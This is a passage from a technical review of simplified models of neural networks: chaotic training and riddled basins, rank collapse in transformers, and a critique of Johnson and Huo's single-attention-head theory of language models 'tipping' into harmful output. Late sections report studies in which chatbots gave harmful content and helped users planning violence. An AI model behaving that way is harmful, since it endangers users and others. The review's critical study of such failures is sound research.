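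Other measurements would distinguish these explanations better. *Intermingled basins in coupled Lorenz systems* looks for the repelling orbits directly. It couples two copies of Lorenz's three equations and finds a negative transverse exponent for coupling strengths between about 0.71 and 3.06. It tests the periodic orbits with up to five turns and finds one that repels over most of this range. Near the lower end of the range, the test would have needed longer orbits, so the check is incomplete even with six variables.

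They also measured how the share of starting points that lead elsewhere changes with distance from the subspace. Under riddling, this share should shrink as a power of the distance but never reach zero. Making the same measurement in a deep network would mean starting training runs closer and closer to a state in which chosen neurons have collapsed.

Changing the symmetries could also help. Ly and Gong predict that two networks with similar instability can differ in reproducibility if they have different invariant subspaces. They cite work in which removing symmetries made outcomes depend less on where training started. This favours an explanation that involves the subspaces over one based on chaos alone, but nobody has yet worked out what the basins look like without the symmetries.

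### Different weights, similar behaviour

A network can behave predictably even when the weights it reaches in training are unpredictable. In the four-weight model, reversing the signs of a₂ and b₂ turns equal neurons into opposite ones without changing any output. The plane of equal neurons and the plane of opposite neurons therefore contain the same functions, 2a tanh(bx), and knowing which plane a run will approach would not help predict which of these functions it ends up with. Divergence to infinity, however, ruins the network.

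The same caution applies to the 1,772 destinations of VGG-12. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with all their weights, does not change the network's output. Two runs that lose different neurons can therefore compute the same function, so the number of destinations overstates how much the trained networks differ in behaviour.

Churn measures behaviour directly, and 2.9 per cent is a real difference. The VGG-12 runs that did not collapse completely averaged 97.6 per cent accuracy. Two classifiers with that accuracy can disagree on at most 4.8 per cent of the test images, since at least one must be wrong wherever they disagree. Overall accuracy is much easier to predict. Its spread across the map is only 0.5 percentage points, so someone could reliably predict how many images a retrained network will get right without knowing which ones.

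BERT's 27 per cent churn is harder to interpret. On a task with two possible answers, average churn cannot exceed twice the average error, so the networks' average error on the reviews must have been at least 13.5 per cent. Some of the churn may come from runs that trained badly rather than from disagreements between good networks, and an average does not separate the two.

Ly and Gong define a functional exponent in the same way as φ, with churn in place of f, and state that it does not measure basin geometry. They also point out that the amount of churn separates the irreproducible runs from the reproducible ones better than the exponent does. A developer who needs consistent answers should therefore report churn on the inputs that matter, whether or not the basins are riddled.

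### Reducing a training run to one number

Ly and Gong's small model is a separate network with its own weights. Another way to reduce training is to record the large network's weights and summarise them. In *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026) reduce the network's whole state to one number per epoch and ask whether the resulting series preserves the largest Lyapunov exponent.

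They train a network with one hidden layer of 64 tanh neurons and about 50,000 weights on MNIST, using gradient descent on all the images at once. They compute the distance between the network's weights at every pair of epochs, then place the epochs along a line so that the distances on the line match those between the weights as closely as possible. With Euclidean distances, this amounts to projecting the weights onto the run's first principal component.

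The researchers initialized 50 networks with random weights and made five copies of each, changing every weight by at most 10⁻⁸. They measured an exponent for how fast the copies separated, first in the full set of weights and then in the single summary number. As the learning rate rose, both exponents became positive over a similar range. The claim that the summary preserves the exponent is based on the similarity between these two curves.

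A projection should usually pass this test. If the gap between two runs grows as e^(λt) along some direction, its projection onto a fixed line grows at the same rate unless the line is perpendicular to that direction. A projection also never lengthens a gap, so sustained exponential growth in the single number implies growth at least as fast in the weights. But the weights could separate in a direction perpendicular to the line, so finding no growth in the single number would not show that training is stable.

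Matching exponents do not make the single number a reduced model either, because no equation gives its next value from its current value alone. Two networks with the same value can be far apart in weight space and change differently at the next training step.

Jiménez-González and colleagues also used the single number to estimate when two training runs stop resembling each other. At a learning rate of 10, these estimates had a correlation of 0.69 with estimates from the runs' test accuracy, so one accounts for about half of the variation in the other. The researchers attribute the mismatch to the accuracy curves, which often look alike even when the weights differ. They tested one small network and left random batches and other architectures to later work.

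Their runs do bear on the explanation for VGG-12. At the same learning rate, the gap grew exponentially for about 30 epochs and then levelled off, and the runs often settled near different final values. The positive exponent describes only the early growth, so it is not evidence of a chaotic attractor. Temporary chaos like this can lead nearly identical starts to different outcomes even if the basins are not riddled. The scatter in outcomes increased sharply at a learning rate of about 7.5, where the network also needed the fewest epochs to reach 90 per cent accuracy.

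## Rank collapse: a failure proved for attention alone

Ly and Gong studied a network with far fewer weights than the ones they wanted to explain. A researcher can also keep a network at full size and delete whole components. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) deleted the transformer's skip connections and MLPs, leaving only a stack of attention layers, which average across tokens. They proved that, under certain conditions, the token vectors become almost identical within a few layers.

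Researchers call this failure rank collapse because a nonzero matrix whose rows are all the same has rank one. When all the token vectors are identical, the network can no longer distinguish the words of a text.

### The bound

Let X be the matrix with one row per token. Its residual, res(X) = X − 1xᵀ, is what remains after subtracting the same vector x from every row. Here 1 is a column of ones, and x is the vector that makes the remainder smallest. The size ‖·‖ of a matrix is the square root of its largest column sum times its largest row sum, both in absolute values. For L layers with H heads each, the theorem is

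‖res(X_L)‖ ≤ c^((3^L − 1)/2) · ‖res(X₀)‖^(3^L), where c = 4βH/√d

The number d is the length of the query and key vectors. In every head, the norm of the matrix that produces the attention scores times the norm of the matrix that transforms the averaged vectors is at most β.

After each layer, the residual is at most c times the cube of the previous one. With c = 0.5 and a starting residual of 1, the bound falls to 0.5, 0.0625, 0.00012 and 9 × 10⁻¹³ over four layers. It falls doubly exponentially because the exponent 3^L grows exponentially with depth L. With the same c but a starting residual of 2, the bound rises to 4 and then 32, so it no longer implies collapse. The bound shrinks only if √c times the starting residual is below 1. Dong and colleagues give the condition as c < 1, which is enough only for inputs with a small residual. In their experiments, however, collapse was much more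 common than the bound guarantees.

The cube arises as follows.

1. Write X as a shared part, 1xᵀ, plus the differences between tokens, R.
2. Each attention score is a product of two token vectors. Multiplying out gives terms that contain R once or not at all, and one term that contains it twice.
3. The terms with at most one R either have no effect on the attention weights or affect every token's weights in the same way. If they were the only terms, every token would receive the same average and all differences would vanish in one layer.
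4. Only the term with two Rs makes the weights differ from token to token. The weights then multiply R once more when attention takes the average, so the surviving differences are of order R³.

An example with two tokens shows the collapse. Their vectors are (1, x) and (1, −x), the score between two tokens is the product of their second coordinates, and each layer replaces a token's vector with the softmax-weighted average of both vectors. The first token has a score of x² with itself and −x² with the other, so its new second coordinate is x·tanh(x²), which is about x³ when x is small. Starting from x = 0.5, the second coordinate falls to 0.12, 0.0018, 6 × 10⁻⁹ and 2 × 10⁻²⁵ over four layers. The first coordinate stays at 1, so the two vectors become practically the same.

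Dong and colleagues stated in their abstract that the theorem applies to attention without skip connections or MLPs. They took it for granted that transformers work, and used the theorem to find out which parts stop attention from collapsing, not to predict how working transformers behave.

### Restoring the deleted parts

With skip connections, information can bypass any layer. Dong and colleagues write the network's output as a sum over paths, each of which passes through one head or none at every layer. Without skip connections, a 12-layer network with one head per layer has a single path through all 12 layers. With them, it has 4,096 paths, of which 12 run through only one layer and one bypasses every layer. The short paths need not collapse as the long ones do.

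They also proved that collapse is not inevitable in networks with skip connections. For infinitely many choices of weights, the final residual is at least as large as the first, at any depth. The simplest choice sets the value weights to zero, so attention adds nothing and the input passes through unchanged. Such a network is useless, but it is a valid counterexample. They left a tight lower bound as an open problem. *Lambda-Skip Connections* (2024) later gave conditions under which scaled skip connections rule out collapse in a network of finite depth.

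MLPs have a weaker effect. Restoring them multiplies c by λ, the largest factor by which an MLP can stretch the differences between its inputs. If λ is large, the bound no longer shrinks, which removes the guarantee of collapse but doesn't prove that the tokens stay apart. An MLP also treats every token the same way, so it can't separate tokens that have become identical.

In their main experiment, Dong and colleagues ran three standard language models, BERT, Albert and XLNet, on 32 128-token excerpts from Wikipedia biographies. At each layer, they measured the residual relative to the size of the token vectors. When they removed the skip connections, all three networks collapsed rapidly, both before and after training. *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) reports the same contrast between networks with and without skip connections.

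The MLPs did not seem to help in this experiment. Dong and colleagues warn against concluding that MLPs never help, because removing the skip connections from a trained network gives its MLPs inputs unlike those they were trained on. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a single layer to continue two circular arcs and then applied it repeatedly. With 32 hidden dimensions and no skip connections or MLPs, the two arcs converged. Adding either skip connections or MLPs stopped the convergence or slowed it drastically.

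They also trained six-layer networks on three small tasks and then isolated paths of different lengths. Paths through a single layer were over 80 per cent accurate at memorising labels and over 60 per cent at sorting letters. Long paths were hardly better than guessing. This fits the theorem, but training had adjusted the paths to work together, so the test doesn't show what long paths could learn by themselves.

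Rank collapse can also be prevented without skip connections. According to *Cutting the Skip* (2025), He and colleagues trained transformers without them in 2023 by modifying the attention layers.

### Layer normalisation and two meanings of rank

Dong and colleagues concluded that layer normalisation plays no role, arguing that it only multiplies the matrix of token vectors from the right, which can't raise its rank. But the theorem is about distance from rank one, and a matrix can come extremely close to rank one without its rank changing. After four layers of the two-token example, x is 2 × 10⁻²⁵ and the matrix still has rank two.

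Their formula also differs from standard layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector across its features. As written, it rescales each feature across the tokens. That would give every feature the same spread at every layer, so the tokens could never become identical.

Wu and colleagues (2024) studied standard layer normalisation in attention networks without skip connections or MLPs. According to Cirrincione's summary in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026), the tokens still collapse exponentially for certain kinds of value weights. For other weights, the tokens need not collapse. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) reports that a network with layer normalisation can settle at states of any rank from one to the maximum, and that masks slow the collapse if they allow each token to attend to only a few others.

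The two-token example can behave in both ways. Say attention multiplies the second coordinate of the average by v, and the vectors start as (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1). Without normalisation and with v = 2, the second coordinate drops to 0.002 and then to 2 × 10⁻⁸. Rescaling both vectors to length √2 before each layer turns the starting vectors into (1, 1) and (1, −1). The second coordinate then grows relative to the first, and the tokens end up pointing in opposite directions. With v = 1, they collapse even with the rescaling. Layer normalisation therefore can't guarantee that tokens stay apart, but it can prevent the collapse that occurs when vectors are so small that their scores are too close to zero.

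Cirrincione proves that, under mild conditions, layer normalisation leaves the exact affine rank of the tokens unchanged. Affine rank is the number of independent directions among the differences between tokens. This doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues, because the rank at one step doesn't determine how close the tokens get after many steps.

Cirrincione also argues that skip connections prevent collapse even without MLPs. The supporting theorem is that attention with a skip connection raises the rank of almost every input whose rank is below the maximum. But those inputs together have zero volume in the space of all matrices, and "almost every" allows exceptions of zero volume. The theorem would therefore hold even if the rank rose for none of them. When all tokens are identical, the rank does not rise, because they receive identical averages and stay identical. Skip connections may still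 prevent collapse on their own, but this theorem doesn't establish it.

The disagreement is partly about what the original paper claimed. In the abstract, Cirrincione identifies the MLP as the remedy proposed in 2021, but Dong and colleagues had called skip connections crucial and given MLPs a lesser role.

### Collapse with every part in place

Skip connections preserve the differences between tokens, but attention adds to what the tokens share. If the shared part grows faster than the differences, the tokens become more alike even though the distance between them doesn't shrink. How fast this happens depends on where the network normalises. The original transformer normalises after adding the skip connection (post-norm), while most later ones normalise only the input to each sublayer (pre-norm).

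The table continues the two-token example with v = 1, starting from (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). It gives the ratio of the second coordinate to the first, which is zero when the tokens are identical.

| Layers | Attention alone | With skip connections, post-norm | With skip connections, pre-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 2 × 10⁻²⁵ | 0.058 | 0.14 |
| 12 | Below 10^(−160,000) | 0.0002 | 0.05 |

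In the pre-norm network, the second coordinate rises from 0.5 to 0.89 over the 12 layers, so the distance between the tokens grows. The ratio of the second coordinate to the first still falls, because the first rises to about 18. The example exaggerates this effect because attention adds a full copy of the shared direction at every layer.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, found the same mechanism in networks that keep skip connections, MLPs and normalisation. They measure similarity as the share of the vectors' total squared length that comes from their mean, so a value of 1 means collapse. At initialisation, each token attends roughly equally to all the tokens before it, and this averaging raises the similarity. By their formula, once the similarity is near 1, each attention layer in a post-norm network with standard initial weights and long texts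 closes about a tenth of the remaining gap to 1. At that rate, 44 layers would close 99 per cent of the gap. The MLPs counteract this only slightly. In a pre-norm network, attention adds relatively less at each deeper layer, so similarity grows more slowly.

The formula relies on several approximations, such as equal correlation between all pairs of tokens, but it matched measurements on 48-layer networks. Wang and colleagues suppressed the growth in similarity by subtracting the averaging component from attention, which supports their explanation of its cause. They also explain that training fails to undo the collapse because, as the vectors grow before normalisation, the normalisation step shrinks the gradients passed back to earlier layers.

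Pre-norm has its own drawback. In *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, Kan, Li and colleagues (2025) could only show that its token vectors grow at most exponentially with depth when training includes weight decay. If the network also normalises the output of each part, the growth is at most linear.

### Small and large weights

Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, also analyse the complete transformer at initialisation. Their theory is exact for infinitely wide networks and infinitely long texts, with corrections for finite ones. Their β is the scale of the initial query and key weights, not the β in the 2021 theorem. For normalised tokens with an average cosine similarity of 0.5, the critical value of β is 2. Below that value, attention is nearly uniform, and a single attention layer without a skip connection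 makes all tokens alike. At β = 4, the layer raises the similarity only to 0.67, but each token attends to a few arbitrary others. This second failure, entropy collapse, makes training unstable.

The theory's remedy is small initial weights and skip connections strong enough for the network's depth. Giorlandino and Goldt tested the theory on a 60-layer BERT network, using two initial settings from each regime. The networks that started in either kind of collapse failed to train.

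A 2025 preprint that Cirrincione cites seems to recommend the opposite, arguing that skip connections don't suffice and that a network needs large weights. Its model keeps attention and skip connections but drops the MLPs and layer normalisation. The preprint concludes that when the model's weights are below a given size, whether initial or trained, a single-layer network can closely match it, a failure the preprint calls layer collapse.

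These two results are about different goals. Small initial weights can make a network trainable, and training can then enlarge them. Layer collapse can also occur while tokens stay distinct. In the network with zero value weights, for example, attention does nothing, so every token keeps its vector.

The preprint's theorem is also weaker than it sounds, because it allows an error proportional to the weight limit η times the size of the input. With small weights, each attention layer adds a vector of at most about that size, so for a fixed number of layers and heads, deleting all the attention layers would cause an error of the same order. The theorem therefore shows only that small weights make attention's contribution small, not that a deep network with small weights computes no more than a shallow one.

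### Weakening the skip connection during training

Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, tested the role of skip connections by weakening them during training. They trained small pre-norm language models with 12 or 24 layers and kept the MLPs and layer normalisation throughout. After 1,500 steps, they gradually lowered the strength of the skip connections from 1 to 0.02. The networks had not collapsed at 0.1 but did collapse at 0.02 to 0.03. Their loss then came close to that of a model that predicts tokens only from their overall frequency, which is the lowest loss a collapsed network can reach according to Wang and colleagues.

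Neither further training nor extra loss terms that rewarded distinct tokens reversed the collapse. In nearly all the collapsed networks, almost no gradient from the task reached the query and key weights, because changing where a token attends has no effect when all tokens are alike. Gradually restoring the skip connections to full strength brought the rank back in all 18 networks, but only once the connections were at least 12 times stronger than when the collapse began. The loss stayed 0.21 to 0.56 nats above that of a healthy network, perhaps partly because of lost training time.

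In these networks, MLPs and layer normalisation weren't enough to prevent collapse. The networks had only 9 to 11 million weights, so the thresholds may differ in larger ones. Hofmann and Mäder also found that rank can fall even when skip connections are intact. A burst of very high learning rates lowered the rank of eight other networks within ten steps. All eight recovered without treatment after a burst at 16 times the normal rate, but none recovered within the time allowed after a burst at 32 times the normal rate.

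Trained networks can collapse at extreme depth too. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) reports experiments that fed the output of GPT2-XL back into its first layer many times. The tokens converged despite the skip connections. GPT2-XL was not built to run this way, so the result applies to the limit as depth grows without bound and doesn't imply collapse in a single pass.

### What the theorem can support

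Most of the apparent contradictions disappear once the models are set side by side.

| Work | Parts kept besides attention | Weights | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, main theorem | None | Any below a bound | Distance from identical tokens |
| Wu and colleagues | Masks, layer normalisation | Any of certain kinds | Long-run rank |
| Preprint on large weights | Skip connections | Any below a bound | Distance from a one-layer network |
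| Cirrincione | Layer normalisation or skip connections | Any fixed weights | Exact rank |
| Giorlandino and Goldt | All | Initial | Cosine similarity |
| Wang and colleagues | All | Initial, then during collapse | Share of the mean vector |
| Hofmann and Mäder | All, with weakened skip connections | During training | Number of directions the tokens span |

People disagree about whether layer normalisation matters largely because some measure exact rank and others measure distance. But no choice of measure fixes the weakness in Cirrincione's theorem on skip connections.

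The 2021 theorem is like the equation y′ = 0.1y in the first two-variable example, which is correct only when someone holds z at zero. The theorem describes a transformer with its skip connections and MLPs switched off. Removing the skip connections from BERT, or weakening them during training, corresponds to holding z at zero, and the tokens collapse as expected.

The theorem therefore supports the claim that skip connections help keep tokens distinct, but not the claim that deep transformers make their tokens indistinguishable, because it omits the parts that prevent this. Forecasting collapse in a complete transformer requires a theory that includes those parts, such as the two theories of initialisation, or a measurement on the network itself. The same requirement applies to attention-only models of output tipping, which are meant to forecast what complete language models will do.

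## Tipping points derived from a simplified transformer

A language model can begin a response with sound content and then shift to content that is false, harmful, repetitive or off-topic. Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, call this change tipping. In papers from April 2025 to July 2026, they trace it to attention and derive formulas for when it occurs. Most of the papers label desirable content B and undesirable content D.

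### A single attention head

The series starts with a single isolated attention head. In *Capturing AI's Attention*, Huo and Johnson (2025) showed that the head's calculation has the same form as a standard physics problem in which pairs of tiny magnets interact at a fixed temperature. Later that month, in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2025) derived what they called an exact formula for when the head's output switches.

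The head works with a few symbols, each of which has a fixed vector. It repeats four steps:

1. Take the dot product of the last symbol's vector with that of every symbol so far.
2. Divide each result by an effective temperature T, take the exponential, and rescale these numbers so that they sum to one. They are the attention weights.
3. Average the symbols' vectors using these weights. The result is the context vector c.
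4. Output the symbol whose vector has the largest dot product with c, and add it to the text.

Suppose the prompt is A and the head has already output n Bs. The last symbol is then a B, so A's weight is proportional to e^(A·B/T) and each B's weight to e^(B·B/T). D beats B when c·D exceeds c·B, which means

n (B·D − B·B) e^(B·B/T) > (A·B − A·D) e^(A·B/T)

The left side is the combined push of the Bs towards D, and the right side is the prompt's push towards B. Solving for n gives the number of Bs before the switch:

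n* = (A·B − A·D) e^(A·B/T) / [(B·D − B·B) e^(B·B/T)], rounded up

For a longer prompt, the numerator sums one such term for each symbol. If A·D is larger than A·B, the output is D from the start. A delayed switch also requires B·D to be larger than B·B, so that each new B favours D over another B. Otherwise the head keeps producing Bs forever.

Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, give the formula in this form, with the toy vectors A = (0.4, −0.3), B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5). The dot products are A·B = 0.32, A·D = 0.21, B·B = 0.64 and B·D = 0.72. With T = 1,

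n* = 0.11 e^0.32 / (0.08 e^0.64) = 0.1515/0.1517 = 0.998

which rounds up to 1. Running the four steps confirms this, though only just. After one B, the scores are 0.50538 for B and 0.50546 for D. Raising T to 1.01 makes n* 1.002, so the head would output two Bs.

The formula also shows how earlier text can change when the switch happens. For the prompt AA, n* is 1.997, which rounds up to 2. Inserting two copies of C = (0.2, 0.2), which favours D over B, lowers n* to 0.14 (rounded up to 1). With C = (−0.2, −0.2) instead, n* rises to 3.34 (rounded up to 4).

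### What the formula is exact of

The word "exact" applies to a network made up of one head that follows those four steps and uses the vectors themselves as queries and keys. Johnson and Huo state in the April 2025 paper that they chose unit matrices for the queries and keys. In *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (2025), they call the formula "essentially exact" for a basic head but expect tipping in a network of many layers to be only "very crudely similar".

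Even for this head, the formula holds only once a B has appeared, because it assumes that the last symbol is a B. For the prompt AC with C = (0.2, 0.2), the formula gives 0.07, which predicts one B before D. But the prompt ends in C, which gives more weight to itself than to A, so the head outputs D immediately. The formula gives the same number for the prompt CA, and in that case the prediction is correct.

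Many more assumptions separate this head from a transformer.

| Full transformer | Formula for n* |
|---|---|
| Many layers | One layer |
| Several heads in each layer | One "effective" head |
| Learned matrices produce queries, keys and values | The symbols' own vectors serve as all three |
| MLPs | None |
| Layer normalisation | None |
| Skip connections | None |
| Information about token order | None |
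| A token's vector depends on the text before it | Each symbol has one fixed vector |
| Individual tokens | Whole phrases or sentences, represented by the average vector for their type of content |
| A separate output matrix scores tens of thousands of possible tokens | Dot products compare B with D |
| Usually a random draw among likely tokens | The highest score always wins |

Johnson and Huo reply that adding MLPs, normalisation and more layers can shift n* but doesn't remove the mechanism. The shift can be large compared with n*. With the vectors in the *Multispin Physics* paper, the formula gives three Bs before the switch. A skip connection, which adds the last symbol's vector once more at full weight, reduces this to one.

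Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, tested the reply on a block with ten heads, normalisation, an MLP and skip connections. Attention alone produced its first D at step 4, and attention with a skip connection at step 2. Across 50 sets of random weights, the full block took 5.1 steps on average, because normalisation cancelled the effect of the skip connection. They conclude that the mechanism survives in a full transformer block. But they had built this block to be close to bare attention. Its query, key and value matrices passed the vectors through almost unchanged. Its MLP had random weights so small that its output was at most a few per cent of the length of the vector it was added to, whereas a trained MLP can have a much larger effect.

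Normalisation also affects whether a delayed switch is possible. B·D can exceed B·B only if D's vector is longer than B's, as it is in the toy example (1.03 against 0.8), so the formula would never give a delayed switch if both vectors had the same length. Johnson and Huo calculate their dot products from unnormalised vectors. A real transformer normalises its final vector and compares it with a separate output vector for each token. Those output vectors can differ in length, so delayed switches remain possible, but under a different condition.

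### Eighteen cases

In February 2026 Johnson and Huo reported tests on six models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 to 410 million parameters each. They asked each model whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people, for a total of 18 cases. A fourth question, about the capital of France, was a control.

To find B and D for each question, the researchers ran six B phrases (such as "The Earth is round") and six D phrases (such as "The Earth is flat") through the model and averaged each set's vectors at the second-to-last layer. They obtained A in the same way from the question plus the first token of the model's answer. If A·D was at least as large as A·B, they predicted an immediate switch; otherwise, they calculated n*.

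This procedure correctly classified the switch as immediate or delayed in 16 of the 18 cases. Always predicting an immediate switch would have been right in 13. Johnson and Huo's significance tests assume a guesser who is right half the time, who would almost never get 16 right. A guesser who is right 72 per cent of the time, like the constant prediction, would get 16 or more right about 9 per cent of the time, even if the cases were independent. They are not independent, because the same three questions recur in every model.

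Johnson and Huo's definition of the observed switch weakens the result further. They recalculate A after each generated token and record the first point at which A·D is at least as large as A·B. The prediction already uses the first of these comparisons, so under the paper's definitions, prediction and observation must agree on the 13 immediate cases. Only the other five cases test the procedure, and it got three of them right.

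The classification also depends almost entirely on whether A is closer to B or to D, as measured by the dot product, so it hardly tests the exponentials in the formula or the number n*. Any theory in which a model's text tends to follow the closer of the two would make nearly the same predictions.

In a second check, Johnson and Huo had the language model Claude label every sentence of the outputs as B or D, without using the vectors. Their own labels agreed with Claude's. The sentence labels and the vectors agreed on whether any D appeared in 16 of the 18 cases, the same score as before. Both disagreements involved negation. The vector for "The Earth is not flat" is close to D, although the sentence means B. These two seem to have been the only cases without a D sentence, so answering "D appears" every time would also have scored 16. The label D was also broad, covering anything incorrect,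 off-topic, harmful or degenerate.

Vectors from the first layer gave wrong predictions. Those from the second-to-last layer worked better, but by that point the full network, including its MLPs and normalisation, has done nearly all its computation. The test therefore shows at most that the full network's late vectors carry some information about what it will write next. It doesn't show that a transformer would still switch at the same point without its MLPs and normalisation.

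### Many layers of attention

Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, extend the theory to any number of layers and restore the skip connections. They first derive an equation for a stack of attention layers with learned matrices. This equation is exact once the attention weights for a given text are known. To get a tipping formula, they reduce each layer to one head, replace the learned matrices with identity matrices and ignore token order. They omit MLPs and normalisation throughout.

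In this model, the last symbol's vector always points along a mixture pA + (1 − p)B, where p is the share that comes from the prompt. As Bs accumulate, p falls, and the output switches to D when p drops below

p* = B·(D − B) / [(A − B)·(B − D)]

For the toy vectors, p* is 0.08/0.19 = 0.42. The number of layers affects p but not p*. Suppose each symbol spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier symbols. After one B, p is 0.25 in a network with one layer, 0.44 with two and 0.97 with twelve. The one-layer network therefore outputs D next, while the two-layer network outputs another B.

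When attention is spread evenly, every symbol comes to resemble the prompt as depth increases, which is a form of rank collapse. Huo and Johnson find that n* then grows without limit. When attention concentrates on very few symbols, n* hardly changes after the first few layers. Whether a one-layer formula can substitute for a deep network thus depends on how that network spreads its attention.

The July paper reports that the theory classified 19 of 21 cases correctly. These are the 18 cases from the May paper plus three from Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, all of which the theory got right. The constant prediction would have scored between 13 and 16, depending on how many of the three new cases were immediate. Huo and Johnson stress that they fitted no parameters to any model, which rules out one way of getting a good score by accident. But the test again uses only the sign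 of A·(D − B) at the second-to-last layer. Because p is never calculated, the test doesn't cover what the many-layer theory adds.

### GPT-2 with parts removed

Huo and Johnson also compared a trained 12-layer GPT-2 with a version that lacked MLPs and another that lacked both MLPs and normalisation. In their published example, all three switch to repetitive output, though the repeated words differ. They conclude that attention is enough to produce tipping, and that the other parts can change when and how it occurs.

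The example shows that trained attention layers can start repeating themselves without MLPs or normalisation. It doesn't show that attention causes the repetition in full GPT-2, because repetition can arise in other ways. If GPT-2 kept its MLPs but each token could attend only to itself, the next token would depend only on the last one, apart from the effect of position. If the model also always chose the most probable token, it would have to repeat the same sequence as soon as any token recurred. So a network with no attention between tokens is also sufficient for repetition. One network can contain both sufficient causes, and removing parts until only one cause is left can't show which of them produced the repetition in the full network.

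A larger experiment on 360 prompts gives a reason to doubt that the stripped and full networks work alike. Huo and Johnson measured how widely each layer spreads its attention, on a scale from 0 (all on one token) to 1 (evenly over all available tokens). In full GPT-2 and in the attention-only version, the spread fell with depth, except at the last layer. In the version with attention and normalisation, it stayed high. Restoring normalisation made the stripped network less like the original, and they matched again only once the MLPs were also restored. Attention also stayed widely spread in a smaller Pythia model with normalisation but no MLPs.

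Huo and Johnson explain this by saying that the two models reach the same state in different ways. Without normalisation, the vectors grow from layer to layer, which makes the dot products larger and concentrates the attention. Normalisation prevents this in full GPT-2, where the learned weights and the MLPs concentrate the attention instead. Huo and Johnson take the shared end state as a sign that it is robust to changes in architecture. That inference is reasonable, but their own explanation counts against the reduced model as an account of the mechanism, because the full network concentrates attention differently.

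Huo and Johnson also intervened in full GPT-2. They made every token attend only to itself, in one layer at a time, and compared the lengths of the cycles in which the output repeated. This changed little in layers with concentrated attention, but in layers with widely spread attention it often left the model repeating a single token. So attention between tokens does affect repetition in the full network, but in these layers it helps prevent the simplest kind, as Huo and Johnson say.

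None of these experiments tests whether growing attention to the accumulated Bs causes a delayed switch, as the formula implies. A direct test would be to take a prompt on which full GPT-2 switches from B to D, reduce only the attention to the earlier Bs, and check whether the switch comes later by the predicted amount.

### Evidence from commercial chatbots

Johnson and Huo can't read the internal vectors of commercial chatbots, so they rely on other people's records of what those chatbots wrote. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found harmful content in 53 per cent of 1,200 ChatGPT-4o responses to high-risk prompts. In another of its studies, eight of ten chatbots helped users who were planning violence in more than half of the responses. Johnson and Huo match features of the first study to terms in the formula. For instance, harm rates varied by topic, as they would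 if A·D − A·B varied by topic. But safety training that covers some topics better than others would produce the same variation.

The May paper calculates A·(D − B) for eight prompts from the ChatGPT study, using Pythia-12B's vectors in place of ChatGPT's. The sign was as expected for all eight. But the prompts were case studies from a report on harmful answers, so a rule that always predicted harm would probably have done as well.

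Johnson and Huo's largest dataset, which researchers at Stanford collected and labelled, contains 207,443 chatbot messages from conversations with 19 people who reported psychological harm. The odds that the next chatbot message was D rose with the share of D content so far (odds ratio 4.7) and when the user's last message was D (2.7). The length of the conversation made almost no difference (1.04). Johnson and Huo argue that their theory predicts this ranking of the three effects and that no rival account does.

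A simpler explanation is that conversations differ from the start. Some users and subjects produce delusional exchanges throughout, and in those conversations a high share of D earlier goes with more D later, whatever happens inside the model. The order of the odds ratios also depends on the units of the variables. Going from no D content to nothing but D content is a much bigger step than adding one message. Johnson and Huo acknowledge that this analysis tests a consequence for behaviour, not the geometry of the vectors. They also say they posted the predictions eleven months before the data appeared. The main text of the April 2025 paper contains the single-head formula but not these predictions about long conversations.

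The May paper answers the general objection that the theory leaves out too much by saying that the omissions are deliberate. Each detail could be added, but the result would amount to rebuilding the AI. Johnson and Huo (2026), in a separate journal article, *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts*, likewise present a minimal mechanism in "a single effective attention head". The July paper calls the single head a massive over-simplification and says that the theory doesn't cover every kind of failure. Simplicity is a good defence of the theory as a warning signal, which only needs to be easy to compute and right often enough. Someone could establish that by measuring missed switches and false alarms on the chatbot in question. Simplicity is a weaker defence of the July paper's suggestion that many AI failures are a "foreseeable engineering risk", with consequences for legal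 responsibility, because this suggestion depends on forecasts that work on deployed systems.

### An outside test of the single-head picture

No independent test of n* seems to have appeared, but two physicists outside the group have tested the idea behind it. In *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025) asked whether the calculation for a single head could predict which of two words GPT-2 rates more likely. Using 20 factual prompts, they did the calculation for each of GPT-2's 144 heads and compared the results with the whole network's output. They used the tokens' original vectors, which ignores whatever earlier layers do to them.

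The strongest correlation between a head and the network's output was about −0.70, so that head tended to favour the word that the network did not. Bhattacharjee and Lee call this strong evidence for the theory and report p < 0.001. That p-value applies to one head chosen in advance, but they picked the strongest of 144. If no head had any real relation to the output, and the heads were independent, at least one would still show a correlation this strong about one time in ten.

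They then removed heads while GPT-2 completed "Lions are carnivores. Cows are". The intact network wrongly scored "omnivores" 0.85 higher than "herbivores" on its internal scale. Removing the head with the best correlation changed this gap to 0.88, and removing a control head with a low correlation raised it to 1.72. Their abstract says that the ablations confirm a causal link, but on this prompt removing the control head had a larger effect than removing the head the theory identified.
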